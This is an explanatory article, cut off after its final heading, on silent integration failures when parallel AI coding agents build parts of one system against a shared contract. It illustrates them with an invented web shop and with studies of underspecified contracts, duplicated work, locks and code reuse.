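# Silent integration failures when parallel coding agents build a shared system

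## Coding agents, shared contracts and failures that raise no error

A silent integration failure is a fault that appears only when separately built parts of a program run together. Neither testing each part on its own nor merging the code reveals it. Programmers have encountered such faults for as long as they have divided up work. The problem now also concerns tools from AI companies in which several agents write different parts of one system at the same time, each relying on a shared description of how the parts fit together.

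### Agents and harnesses

A coding agent is a language model that reads, writes and runs code in a loop to complete a programming task. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and manages the workspace. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) repeats a formula that practitioners use, "Agent = Model + Harness". According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the loop in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, has three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. An agent asked to fix failing tests might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again.

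The context window contains all of the model's current input: the conversation so far, the files it has opened, the output of its commands and its standing instructions. The window's size is limited. When it fills up, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. A new session starts with a fresh window. An agent's information about the rest of a project is therefore limited to what someone put into its window and what it looked up.

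### Several agents at once

Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code can all put more than one agent on a task. Usually a main agent divides the task, starts subagents with their own context windows, and combines their results. A Kimi Code subagent cannot see the main agent's conversation. It gets a written task description and sends back only its final result, according to Moonshot AI's *Agents and subagents*. OpenAI's *Subagents* describes a release of Codex that keeps up to six agent threads open by default, waits for all of them, and then returns one combined response. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, tested a newer version of Codex, in which the main agent exchanges messages with the subagents while doing its own share of the work.

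Claude Code has the most variants. Besides ordinary subagents, Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes background sessions that a person starts and checks on later, "agent teams" whose members message one another directly (experimental and off by default), and dynamic workflows, in which the model writes a script that starts the agents. One workflow can run dozens to hundreds of agents, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*.

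Agents do work at this scale in practice. On the hard tasks of LoopsBench, a benchmark of long programming projects with dependent stages, Li and colleagues counted an average of 134 subagents per task for Claude Code, with about 25 active at the peak. Kimi Code created half as many but had 37 active at once. Codex stayed with small groups, averaging between one and three at the peak across the groups of tasks. (Parallel work also used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens, the units of text in which providers bill.)

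In one of their runs, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for biological sequence data. The main agent wrote the common code first: a file reader, a dispatcher that passes each command to the right function, and a build script. At 17.5 minutes it handed 22 commands to 20 subagents, which all started within 11 seconds. It then waited for the whole batch, assuming a subagent could take up to two hours. Two subagents reported back. The deadline cut off the other 18, and the main agent never reached the integration and final tests it had planned. The program built successfully but passed only 92 of 440 tests. One of the missing pieces was the `seq` command, for which the assigned subagent had written no code.

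### Branches, worktrees and what a merge compares

Most teams keep their code in Git, a version control system that records a project's history as a chain of snapshots, or commits. A branch is a line of commits that splits off from the main one, so unfinished work doesn't affect other people's work. By default, a folder on disk shows one branch at a time, which is awkward when several agents work at once. A worktree is an additional working folder with its own files and branch, attached to the same history, so each agent can work in a separate folder. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* recommends running three to five sessions in parallel, each in its own worktree.

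This keeps agents from overwriting each other's files, but it also means that an agent does not see what the others are doing. According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, a new worktree starts by default from the project's main branch on the remote server, so it lacks any work that other agents have not yet merged there.

To merge two branches, Git finds the last version they had in common and looks at what each side has changed since. If only one side changed an area of a file, Git takes over that change verbatim, according to the manual page for its merge command. If both sides changed the same area in different ways, Git stops, marks the place and leaves the decision to whoever is merging. A clash like this, which version control detects and reports, is called a textual conflict.

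A semantic conflict occurs when two changes merge without a textual conflict but behave wrongly together. Git's maintainer, Junio Hamano, gives an example in *Fun with recreating evil merge* (2015). One branch renames a function from `F` to `newF`. Another branch, started before the renaming, adds a new call to `F` elsewhere. The changes are unlikely to touch the same lines, so Git combines them, and the merged program calls a function that no longer exists. Somebody has to correct the call by hand, because the corrected line appears in neither branch and an automatic text merge would not produce it.

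Git merges text without interpreting it, so it works on files in any programming language and on plain prose. This also means that, as *AI agent collisions* (Hall, 2026) puts it, "A clean merge only proves Git could combine the files." *Semistructured Merge* (Apel, Liebig and colleagues) compares purely text-based merge systems with "structured" ones, which use knowledge of a particular programming language, and proposes a system in between. Such knowledge helps a tool recognise a function, but not determine whether a number stands for cents or euros.

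### The contract, and an invented web shop

Agents that cannot see each other's work need a contract to build against. Here, a contract is the shared description of how components fit together: names, inputs, outputs, data formats, and rules that must hold. The component that provides an interface is the producer, and a component that relies on it is a consumer. Díaz and colleagues use "contract" more broadly, for the specification that binds people and agents to each other.

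An invented example will make the terms concrete. Three agents are building a web shop. The first has the catalogue, the second billing, the third payments; each of these is a workstream, the part of the system that one agent has to build. Their contract has two lines:

```
get_price(item)        returns a number of cents
charge(card, amount)   returns a status
```

The catalogue is the producer of `get_price`, and payments is the producer of `charge`. Billing is a consumer of both. It gets the price of each item in the basket, adds up the prices and charges the customer's card.

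Agreeing on the interface before anyone builds on it is standard advice. UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a university lecture, draws the work as a graph in which the interface comes first, the components that depend on it then go ahead side by side, and nothing moves on until the combined code has passed integration tests. The lecture also has a rule for deciding which tasks may run together. Write R for the set of files a task reads and W for the set it writes. Tasks A and B are independent if

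W(A) ∩ (R(B) ∪ W(B)) = ∅ and W(B) ∩ (R(A) ∪ W(A)) = ∅,

that is, if neither task writes a file that the other reads or writes. The web shop passes easily. Each agent writes in its own folder, and all three read the contract without changing it. But the rule counts files, and the lecture adds a caution that matters a good deal more here: a shared rule that is still changing ties agents together even if they have no file in common.

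### Tests that each agent can pass alone

A unit test runs one component on a known input and compares the result with the expected one, while an integration test runs several real components together. An agent in its own worktree can write unit tests from the start, but it needs the other components for an integration test, and those may not exist yet.

Programmers get round this with stand-ins. A stub is a temporary component with the right interface and no real behaviour, written so that others can start work. A mock replaces a real component inside a test. Usage varies. Batchelder (2007), in *XUnit patterns*, repeats Martin Fowler's definitions, under which a stub gives canned answers to calls during a test and a mock also carries expectations about the calls it will receive. *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies* describes a temporary test stub, which stands in for code nobody has written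 yet and is closer to the sense of "stub" used here. It also includes a table of the conflicting names that different authors use. The distinction matters below because a stub occupies the finished component's place in the system and somebody has to replace it, while a mock stays in the tests.

Tests that use a mock can miss a misread contract when the same agent writes both the mock and the code being tested. The billing agent has no payments component, so it writes a mock of `charge` from its own reading of the contract. If that reading is wrong, the code and the mock are wrong in the same way, and the tests pass.

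Suppose a mug costs €19.99. The contract fixes the unit for `get_price` and leaves it open for `charge`.

1. The catalogue agent returns 1999 for the mug. Its unit test expects 1999 and passes.
2. The billing agent takes it that amounts are in cents everywhere. In its test a mock of `get_price` returns 1999, a mock of `charge` receives 1999 and answers "ok", and the test passes.
3. The payments agent takes `amount` to be in euros. Its test charges 20 to a test card, checks that a mock bank received a request for €20, and passes.
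4. Git merges three folders that do not overlap.
5. A customer buys the mug and pays €1,999. The status is "ok".

A type checker, which verifies that each function receives the kind of data it accepts, would not help either, because 1999 is a valid number in both readings.

### Three conditions and four types

The web shop fault meets the three conditions for a silent integration failure: each part passes its tests alone, the merge is clean, and the combined system behaves wrongly. Recognising the wrong behaviour requires knowing what the shop is supposed to do, because nothing in the catalogue, billing or payments code marks €1,999 as the wrong price for a mug. The failure is "silent" in that the unit tests and the merge raise no error. An integration test that bought the mug with all three real components and checked the charge at the bank would expose it.

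Other faults are similar but not silent. Hamano's renamed function is a semantic conflict, but it often produces an error. In many languages the compiler rejects the merged program, and in others the program stops with an error when it reaches the bad call. The missing `seq` command in the seqtk run also produced an error, because the rebuilt program returned "unrecognized command". The missing command would have been much harder to notice if the subagent had left a stub that accepted it, printed nothing and reported success.

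Silent failures among parallel agents come about in four main ways:

- The contract leaves a point open, and two agents settle it differently.
- Two agents build the same thing without knowing it, and the merged system contains two versions that can disagree.
- Somebody changes the contract while work is under way, and an agent that misses the change goes on building against a stale version.
- A placeholder component, meaning a stub or near-empty component, stays where the finished one should be, and the checks accept it.

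### The same trouble in human teams

These failures predate AI. One developer could always change an interface in the same week that another wrote a caller for its old form, and Hall remarks that such collisions are older than Git.

David Parnas's 1972 paper *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* discusses how to divide a program so that people can work on the pieces separately. Programmers at the time usually made each processing step a module. The modules then had to share detailed data formats, so changing a format affected many of them. Parnas proposed that each module instead hide one design decision that is likely to change, a principle now known as information hiding. The interfaces then consist mostly of function names and the number and types of their parameters. People can settle these early, so independent work can start sooner. The web shop contract is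 this kind of interface, and the price of the mug shows how much names and types can leave out.

Human teams have filled such gaps largely by talking. In *Splitting the Organization and Integrating the Code* (1999), James Herbsleb and Rebecca Grinter studied a software project spread over distant sites. They found that integration was the hardest part and attributed this largely to the breakdown of informal communication between the sites. The project had plans and interface specifications, but it lacked the chance conversations in which one developer learns what another has assumed.

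A Kimi Code subagent has only its task description to go by. A Claude Code subagent also starts fresh unless it is a "fork", which begins with a copy of the conversation so far. Developers on one team absorb its conventions over months and may share assumptions that nobody wrote down, but two fresh subagents share only what their instructions contain and any habits from training.

Agents' speed makes this worse. Hall notes that agents can finish competing implementations before any person has looked at either. Díaz and colleagues point out that code review practices developed around code that people write at a human pace.

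Agents lack informal talk partly because of how their harnesses are designed, and some harnesses now offer channels for it. Members of a Claude Code agent team can message each other, while ordinary subagents, according to Anthropic, report only to the conversation that started them. Even with a channel, an agent has to realise that there is something to ask. In the web shop, the billing agent assumed amounts were in cents and the payments agent assumed they were in euros, and neither had any reason to ask.

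## Gaps in the contract that agents fill differently

The web shop's contract didn't specify the unit of money. Another contract might omit a field name, the format of an identifier or the path where a program looks for a setting. Such a gap is the simplest way for parallel work to go wrong. Neither agent has to make a mistake, because either choice would have worked if both agents had made it.

When the contract leaves a behavior unspecified, an agent's code still has to do something. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) gives the example of a function that computes a sphere's volume from its radius. The request does not cover negative radii, but the function will handle them somehow, and nothing in the code marks this as the model's choice. Tests often miss the choice too. Mitsui built 40 small tasks, each with one behavior deliberately left unspecified and two reference programs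 that differed only in that behavior, and had three models write 600 test suites from the task descriptions. In 42.7% of the suites, no test distinguished the two programs.

### Eight agents and seventeen bugs

A blog post by an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Dennis Traub's *My 8 Agents Wrote Perfect Components*, describes such gaps in a larger project. Traub started eight agents at once to build a web application on AWS: definitions of the cloud infrastructure, a browser interface and a Java backend. The plan covered every component, and all eight agents delivered clean code that compiled. The components did not work together. Traub lists 17 bugs, all at the boundaries:

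| Open point | One side | Other side | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database columns | `passenger_id`, `full_name` | `id`, `name` | Backend crashes on starting |
| Web addresses | `/approve`, `/generate` | `/voucher/approve`, `/voucher/generate` | Every call returns "404" |
| Request fields | Service requires four | Backend sends three | Service rejects every approval |
| User identifier | `pax-` or `PAX-` before the ID | ID alone | No user lookup finds anyone |
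| Response format | JSON | XML | Every status lookup returns "not found" |
| Paths of twelve stored settings | `/${AppName}/test/data/rds-secret-arn` | `/${AppName}/${Env}/data/rds-password-secret-arn` | App fails on each one |

The last row accounts for 12 of the 17. One part of the infrastructure code stored a setting under one path, and another part looked for it under a different one.

Most of these bugs were silent only until the application ran, when they would cause a crash or a 404 that is hard to overlook. The response format bug would have gone unnoticed for longer. In Traub's sample data, the service reports that it has found an item and gives its warehouse shelf, but the backend looks for XML tags, finds none and reports "not found". A user would see the same response for an item that really is missing, so they could not tell the two cases apart. Three of the bugs would also have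 appeared only after somebody had fixed the ones before them.

Traub found the bugs before deploying anything, by giving a review agent one instruction: trace the data from the user's login through the form submission to the calls to other services. At each boundary between components, the agent compared what one component sent with what the next one expected. None of the eight builder agents could have made this comparison, because each had the plan and its own component but not the details the others had chosen. According to Traub, the review found every bug in a single pass.

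This is a single first-hand account by a vendor's employee, and Traub gives no separate count of the bugs that readers could use to check "every one". Two readers replied with similar experiences. One, who runs about ten agents on a large website, had seen agents diverge in the same way even when they worked one after another.

### A specification thinned in four steps

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, produced this kind of failure on purpose, to measure how much a fuller description helps. The material was 51 small Python classes from a benchmark called ClassEval. A class bundles some stored data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Two agents each wrote every other method of a class. Neither could see the other's code or the constructor, the piece that sets up the stored data, so they had to arrive at the same data structures from the written specification.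 It came in four versions:

- L0 had the method signatures (names and parameters), full descriptions that covered edge cases and named the data structures, and worked examples.
- L1 dropped the worked examples.
- L2 kept only simplified descriptions. "Add to the job_listings list" became "Publish positions".
- L3 had the signatures and nothing else.

Chacón Sartori also gave the agents opposing habits. The instructions told one to store collections as lists, which keep items in order, and the other to use dictionaries, which file items under keys. Code written for one usually fails on the other. A program then pasted the two sets of methods together and ran the benchmark's tests. For comparison, a single agent with no such instruction wrote the whole class with the constructor in view. All of them ran Claude Sonnet 4. The average share of tests passed was:

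| Specification | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 88.6% | 58.2% |
| L1 | 77.8% | 43.0% |
| L2 | 66.0% | 36.5% |
| L3 | 55.8% | 24.6% |

The pair of agents scored more than twice as high with the full specification as with bare signatures. But the single agent gained about as many points, so the pair stayed roughly 30 points behind at every level of detail, even with the full specification. In a repeat with a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap ranged from 25.5 to 38.8 points.

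Part of the gap comes from the constructor, which only the single agent could see. To isolate its effect, Chacón Sartori tested one agent and two agents, each with the constructor visible and hidden. Averaged over the four levels, a single agent passed 72.3% of tests with the constructor and 61.1% without it, while a pair passed 56.6% and 41.2%. Even when both agents in the pair had the same constructor and were told to keep it unchanged, they trailed the single agent by 15.7 points. When they also had the full specification, the gap was 17.6 points.

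Chacón Sartori attributes this remainder to independent work itself, and treats it as evidence that the planted habits did not create the gap. The second conclusion does not follow, because the pair still had opposing list and dictionary instructions in this experiment, which may account for some of the 15.7 points. Separating the two effects would require testing a pair with no planted habits.

### Diagnosis without repair

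Before each merge, a small program compared the structure of the two agents' code and reported clashes, such as `students` being a list in one half and a dictionary in the other. It made no model calls. When the agents had only bare signatures, the program flagged 30 classes, and 29 of them later failed more than half their tests. With the full specification, only 10 of 23 flagged classes failed, because two halves can store data differently and still work together. The program also missed over a third of the failures across all levels of specification. It could not detect cases where both agents used dictionaries but gave the keys different names.

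Chacón Sartori then tested whether these reports helped to repair the code. A merging agent received two conflicting halves of a class, both written from signatures alone, and had to combine them into one working class. With only the signatures, it passed 52.7% of tests, and adding the conflict report left that figure unchanged. With the full specification, it passed 88.9%, about the same as a single agent working alone, and adding the report lowered this to 82.3%. The report apparently didn't help in the signatures-only case because it showed that the halves disagreed about `students`, but not which of them was right. In one class, which kept student grades, the merging agent passed 14 of 31 tests with signatures alone, 2 with signatures and the report, and 30 with the full specification.

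Merging may have contributed little to the success with the full specification. An agent that has a complete description of a small class can ignore both halves and write the class from scratch. It cannot do this when the system is too large for one agent, which is often why people divide the work.

There are other reasons to trust the direction of the effect more than its size, and not to apply the percentages to real projects. Assigning alternate methods of one small class to different agents forces them to share internal data structures, which Parnas's information hiding is meant to avoid. The models come from one family and are no longer recent. In the student grades example, the agents also changed the parameters of methods whose signatures the specification fixed, so the planted habits cannot explain every failed test.

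### The same gap without planted habits

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, found a similar gap with a newer model and no instructions to disagree. They wrote pairs of tasks for existing software projects. The tasks in each pair were useful separately but had to share an interface, and an integration test passed only if both sides agreed on that interface. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 86% of cases when given both tasks. Two agents given one task each, unaware of each other, succeeded in 57%. Across six combinations of harness and open-weight model, average success fell from 72% with one agent to 53% with two.

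The researchers also read through the failed Claude runs. In 53% of the parallel failures on these shared-interface tasks, the two halves merged successfully but differed on a name, a signature or the shape of the data. In one example from the paper, a lookup function returns a list to a caller that needs a dictionary, the same clash that Chacón Sartori had to provoke.

These agents had no contract at all, which is a harsher condition than having an incomplete one, but it does occur in practice. Li and colleagues list a missing interface contract among the failure patterns in their agent runs.

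### Twenty-eight boundaries

Small risks at each boundary add up. Eight agents form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, so a system that eight agents build has up to 28 pairwise boundaries. Suppose each one fits with probability 0.98, independently of the rest. The probability that all of them fit is

0.98²⁸ ≈ 0.57.

To raise the probability that all these boundaries fit to 0.95, each would have to fit with probability 0.998. With 20 agents, the number Kimi Code started in the seqtk run, there are up to 190 boundaries. If each of the 190 fits with probability 0.98, the probability that they all fit falls to about 0.02.

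The 0.98 in this calculation is an assumption. Most systems have fewer boundaries than pairs. In the web shop, for example, the catalogue and payments never exchange anything. But a single boundary can contain many points that the contract leaves open, as Traub's twelve paths suggest.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption when all the agents run the same model, since they will often fill a gap in the same way. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, took short Python exercises, made their descriptions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and had each of three models solve every exercise ten times. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the exercises. Different models agree less. On one set of ambiguous tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, found that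 two answers from GPT-4 gave different test results 31% of the time, while two answers from a mixed pool of models did so 57% of the time. (The models in that comparison are old by now.)

Shared habits make boundaries tend to succeed or fail at the same time. If all 28 boundaries depended on a single habit, the probability that everything fits would be 0.98. If no project ever had more than one bad boundary, it would be 1 − 28 × 0.02 = 0.44. When each boundary fits with probability 0.98, the probability that they all fit can therefore be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.98, and it is 0.57 if boundaries fail independently.

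It is hard to say how much shared habits help in practice. Richter and Papadakis repeated the same prompt, whereas parallel agents get different ones. For example, the billing agent could see `get_price`, which uses cents, while the payments agent was writing code that connects to a bank. Even a repeated prompt can produce different results. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that seven runs of Claude Opus 4.6 with an identical set-up each produced between 10 and 17 source files. In the pairs that Mediratta and colleagues tested, both agents ran the same model, but this did not prevent failures.

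Coding agents can also agree on a wrong answer. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents with various models write the same missile-defence program in three languages. The 48 versions that passed a first screening were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the joint failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had several programs vote on each answer. When one model had written all the programs, voting brought less than 30% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

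Both studies compared alternative versions of one program, but their findings also apply to neighbouring components. If billing and payments misread the contract in the same way, they work together but give the customer the wrong result. Comparing the two components, as Traub's review agent did, would not reveal the error. Mixing models from several companies should reduce such shared errors, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they are more common among models from the same developer. However, the figures from Yang and colleagues suggest that mixing models would also cause more mismatches between components.

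### How far a fuller contract helps

The obvious reply is to write down more. Traub's advice is to pull every shared detail out of the plan into one reference file before the agents start, and to give that file to all of them. Chacón Sartori's results point the same way. A file that fixed the column names, addresses and paths would have prevented most of the bugs in Traub's table, provided the agents followed it. (Software can check part of that automatically, as *AECP* (2026) does for signatures.)

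However, somebody has to write the file. Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes that specifications are a simpler substitute for programs. The Phoenix Architecture's *When Does a Specification Become a Program?* (2026) summarizes the economic argument that if describing a program precisely enough for an agent takes the same thinking as programming it, the hard part remains. Mitsui remarks that a requirement that settled every such question "would be the program".

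*A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code* argues that a specification stands for a set of possible programs, and that it is detailed enough once its author would be happy with any reasonable member of the set. Someone who wants to convert miles to kilometres may not care whether the program multiplies by 1.6, 1.61 or 1.609. By the same reasoning, a contract between agents can be much shorter than the code, because it has to settle only what crosses a boundary. The catalogue agent can still decide how the catalogue stores its prices internally.

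When several agents build a system, though, the contract may need to specify details its author doesn't care about. The shop's owner does not care whether `charge` takes cents or euros, because a working shop could use either, but the two agents have to use the same one. An author who writes down only what matters to the owner will tend to leave out details like this.

Models can help look for gaps, but they raise many false alarms. When Mitsui asked a model to review a requirement with a planted open point, the model named that point in all 30 reviews. But it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17.3% of the points concerned the planted one. In tests by Yang and colleagues, models called clear requirements ambiguous about as often as they did ambiguous ones.

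Mitsui turns each point on a long list into a concrete choice. For each point, a model writes two throwaway programs that differ only there, and the method keeps a candidate input only if the two programs give different results on it when run. A person then picks the right result. In the web shop, the question might be whether `charge(card, 1999)` takes €19.99 or €1,999 from the card, and the answer would go into the contract as an example. In tests on 40 planted points, the method produced an example that captured the intended decision for 85% of the points with one model and 90% with the other. Each test used a single function with one planted point, whereas a real contract has many points and a person has to decide every one.

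More text also leaves more room for contradictions. *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) reports on whenwords, a project published as a detailed specification and a set of tests, with no code, for agents to implement. The text specified rounding up in several situations where three of the tests required rounding down. An outside contributor found the conflict after release. If one agent worked mainly from the text of such a contract and another from the tests, both could follow the contract and still write code that behaves differently.

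Some details are also unknown until somebody starts building. Marc's Blog (2025) calls specifications "loops" that take shape in a conversation between developer and model as the program grows. Suppose the web shop's bank requires a reference number with every charge, but nobody knew about it when the contract was written. The payments agent learns of the requirement only when it connects to the bank. By then the billing agent may have written all its calls to `charge` with two parameters.

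## Duplicated work and duplicated components

The web shop's contract gives each agent a component to build. It doesn't mention the smaller pieces those components need, such as a function that rounds prices or a data type for addresses. Any agent that needs one can write it, and so can every other agent. Duplication takes three forms:

- Two agents do the same task, for example by fixing the same bug.
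- Two agents with different tasks each write their own version of something both tasks need: a helper function, a data type, a database table.
- One agent rebuilds something that the repository (the project's stored code and history) already contains.

All three waste effort. They become silent integration failures when two versions end up in the merged system and give different answers.

In *Agentic Drift*, Sverre describes duplicated work from experience with five to eight agents on one codebase. One agent added a feature to detect which language models are available. Another agent, working on a different problem, built the same feature under a different class name. A third wrote its own version into the feature it was building. The code compiled and the tests passed, but each version was built on slightly different assumptions. After one stretch of parallel work, deciding what to merge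 and in what order took Sverre longer than building any single feature.

### When Git notices a duplicate

Git compares text in files, so whether it reports a duplicate depends on where the agents put their code:

| What two agents add | What happens |
|---|---|
| The same file with different contents | Textual conflict |
| Two files with different names | Clean merge, and both versions stay |
| Two functions with the same name, far apart in one Python file | Clean merge, and the later definition silently replaces the earlier one |
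| Two database scripts that create the same table | Clean merge, but the second script usually fails when it runs |
| The same two scripts with the instruction "create if it does not exist" | Clean merge, and the database silently skips the second definition |

An agent that rebuilds existing code in a new file causes no textual conflict either.

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, replayed merges between pairs of agent-written pull requests (proposals to merge a branch, which others can review first) that had been open at the same time in the same repository. Of the conflicts Git reported, 15.1% were "add/add" conflicts, in which both sides had created the same file with different contents. This figure leaves out duplicates with different file names, which would have merged cleanly and which the study did not look for.

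### One price, two rounding rules

Suppose the web shop holds a half-price sale. The catalogue shows the sale price on the product page, and billing works it out again at the checkout. The contract requires whole cents, so each agent writes a rounding helper in its own folder:

```
catalogue/prices.py    floor(x + 0.5)    12.5 → 13
billing/money.py       round(x)          12.5 → 12
```

The catalogue's helper rounds halves up. Billing's helper uses Python's built-in `round`, which takes a half to the nearest even number. Both rules are standard. (Always rounding halves up makes long sums drift upwards, which rounding to even avoids.)

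In a half-price sale, a 25-cent sticker should cost 12.5 cents. The product page shows 13 cents, but billing charges 12. The catalogue agent's test checks for 13 and the billing agent's test checks for 12. Both pass because each agent took the expected value from its own rounding rule, and neither test calls the other agent's helper. Git merges the two new files without a conflict because they are in different folders.

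Even an integration test could miss this. The helpers disagree only on exact halves that follow an even number. One rounds 12.5 to 13 and the other rounds it to 12, but both round 13.5 to 14. In a half-price sale, they disagree if the original price in cents leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The €19.99 mug leaves a remainder of 3, so both helpers round half its price, 999.5 cents, to 1000. The same holds for every price that ends in 99 cents, because 100 is divisible by 4. A test that buys the mug therefore passes here, although it would have exposed the earlier €1,999 charge. A test that buys a notebook at €4.49 would reveal the fault, because the page would show 225 cents and the bill 224.

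The contract also doesn't say how to round halves. With a single shared helper, that gap would have been harmless, because the page and the bill would always agree. Adding the rule to the contract would fix the sticker's price but still leave two helpers. If the shop later changed its rounding rule and somebody updated only one of them, the mismatch would return.

### Agents that choose the same task

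Agents that run the same model share habits, which can help their components fit together but are a drawback when the agents choose their own work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents built a fantasy game for the web. In an early version, 30 agents running the same model started at the same moment, and 18 created a branch called "mvp-game-loop".

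Eighteen agents form 153 pairs, out of 435 pairs among all 30, so at least 35% of pairs picked the same name. Had each agent chosen at random from 30 equally likely names, about 3% of pairs would have matched. In general, if agents choose independently and each picks option i with probability pᵢ, the probability that two of them collide is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The sum grows as the choices concentrate on a few tasks. A long list of possible tasks therefore does little to prevent duplicated work if most agents consider the same one the obvious place to start.

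Agents that use the same branch name may still be doing different work, and Git usually rejects a push that clashes with someone else's branch. In another Anthropic experiment, researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, even though they could have talked to each other first. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, since they will have different contexts and come from different companies.

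Duplicate tasks occur in real projects. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests by five coding agents for *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). In 142 cases, the project's maintainers pointed to another pull request that already contained the work. Some of these may not involve two agents picking the same task. For instance, one maintainer closed a pull request because a later one had combined it with other changes. The study also covers only rejected pull requests, so it leaves out any duplicates that were merged because nobody noticed them.

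### Locks without a record of finished work

A common remedy is a lock: an agent claims a task before starting, and the others leave it alone. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, tested how far this goes with grite, Sarkar's own open-source tool for coordinating agents. Grite keeps a log of claims and completed tasks inside the Git repository, so the log travels with ordinary fetches and pushes. The experiment compared three set-ups with 2 to 32 agents. In one, agents picked tasks freely. In another, each took a temporary lock before starting a task. In the third, they also checked a shared record and skipped tasks that somebody had already finished. With 32 agents, the results were:

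| Set-up | Completed tasks that repeated finished work | Different tasks completed per round |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 2.33 |
| Locks only | 64% | 3.84 |
| Locks and shared record | 0% | 8.00 |

The agents in this experiment were scripted programs, not language models. They drew tasks from an abstract pool and wrote no code. Sarkar states this in the paper, but the abstract includes the 78% and the 0% without this detail, so a summary based on the abstract can easily present them as measurements of AI agents.

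The percentages also depend on the size of the pool, since more agents sharing the same tasks collide more often. The 0% follows almost directly from the rules: agents that never work on a task at the same time and skip every finished one have no way to finish it twice. The result for locks alone is more useful, because it exposes a mistake that a real harness could make:

1. Agent A locks the task "write the tax table", finishes it and releases the lock.
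2. Agent B looks for work and picks the same task. The lock is free.
3. Agent B writes the tax table again.

A lock stops two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the lock is released, nothing distinguishes a finished task from one that nobody has started. Sarkar's scripts could not check the code for the table first. A language model might, but it would not find the table if its worktree predated A's merge.

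In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used lock files to divide work among 16 agents. Each agent wrote a small file naming its task and deleted the file when it was done. Early on, each agent picked a different failing test to work on, and the agents could tell which work was finished by checking which tests passed. This stopped working when every agent got stuck on the same compiler bug.

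Even a perfect record covers only tasks on the list. Sverre's three agents each had a different open task, and all three tasks included the duplicated feature. Sarkar acknowledges that the measure of duplicate work misses partial overlap like this.

### Rebuilding what the repository already has

*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for the remaining form of duplication, with 75 chains of five tasks each, set in five Python libraries. Each task starts with a fresh agent session, but the code from earlier tasks stays in place. The task descriptions list the functions that earlier sessions wrote and encourage the agent to reuse them, but never name the library's own functions, which the agent has to find. The researchers ran four models in two harnesses, for a total of 3,000 task runs.

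Even the best combination failed to call 24.3% of the library functions that a reference solution used, and 13.6% of the functions from earlier sessions. The researchers counted a function as rebuilt if the new code called at least 80% of the functions that the original calls, but not the original itself. By this measure, 13.8% of chains contained a rebuilt function after the first task and 50.8% after the fifth, while the share of tests passed barely changed.

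Agents missed library functions partly because they read a smaller share of the relevant ones in later tasks, falling from 83.6% during the first task to 35.4% during the fifth. In their own earlier code, every combination read at least 98.9% of the relevant functions but called only 67% to 86% of them.

These measures are approximate, since a good solution can differ from the reference. The agents also worked in sequence and had access to all the earlier code, whereas a parallel agent in its own worktree doesn't have the other agents' unmerged helpers.

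Evidence from real projects is thinner. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri et al., 2026) analysed 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project. It used a model to turn each function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. Each pull request's score was the highest similarity between any of its new functions and any existing function. The average score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people. This suggests that agents repeat existing code more, but it comes from one project, and the score does not measure how many functions were true duplicates. A pull request that adds more functions also has more chances of a high score.

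Huang and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were, if anything, friendlier than their comments on people's. They suspect that reviewers overlook the redundancy, but friendly comments are weak evidence of this because a reviewer can point out a duplicate politely.

In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) checked 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% referred to something that already existed elsewhere in the repository. In one, the reviewer recommended an existing function as the more common way to do the job. Not all these comments concern duplication, and Farrag's method misses many references, so the 6.5% is not an estimate of how often reviewers catch duplicates. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' pull requests and people's.

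Catching duplicates this way takes a reviewer who knows the rest of the code and has time to read the change. Such reviewers are harder to find as the number of pull requests grows. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub counted more than 17 million agent pull requests a month in June 2026.

### What clone detectors miss

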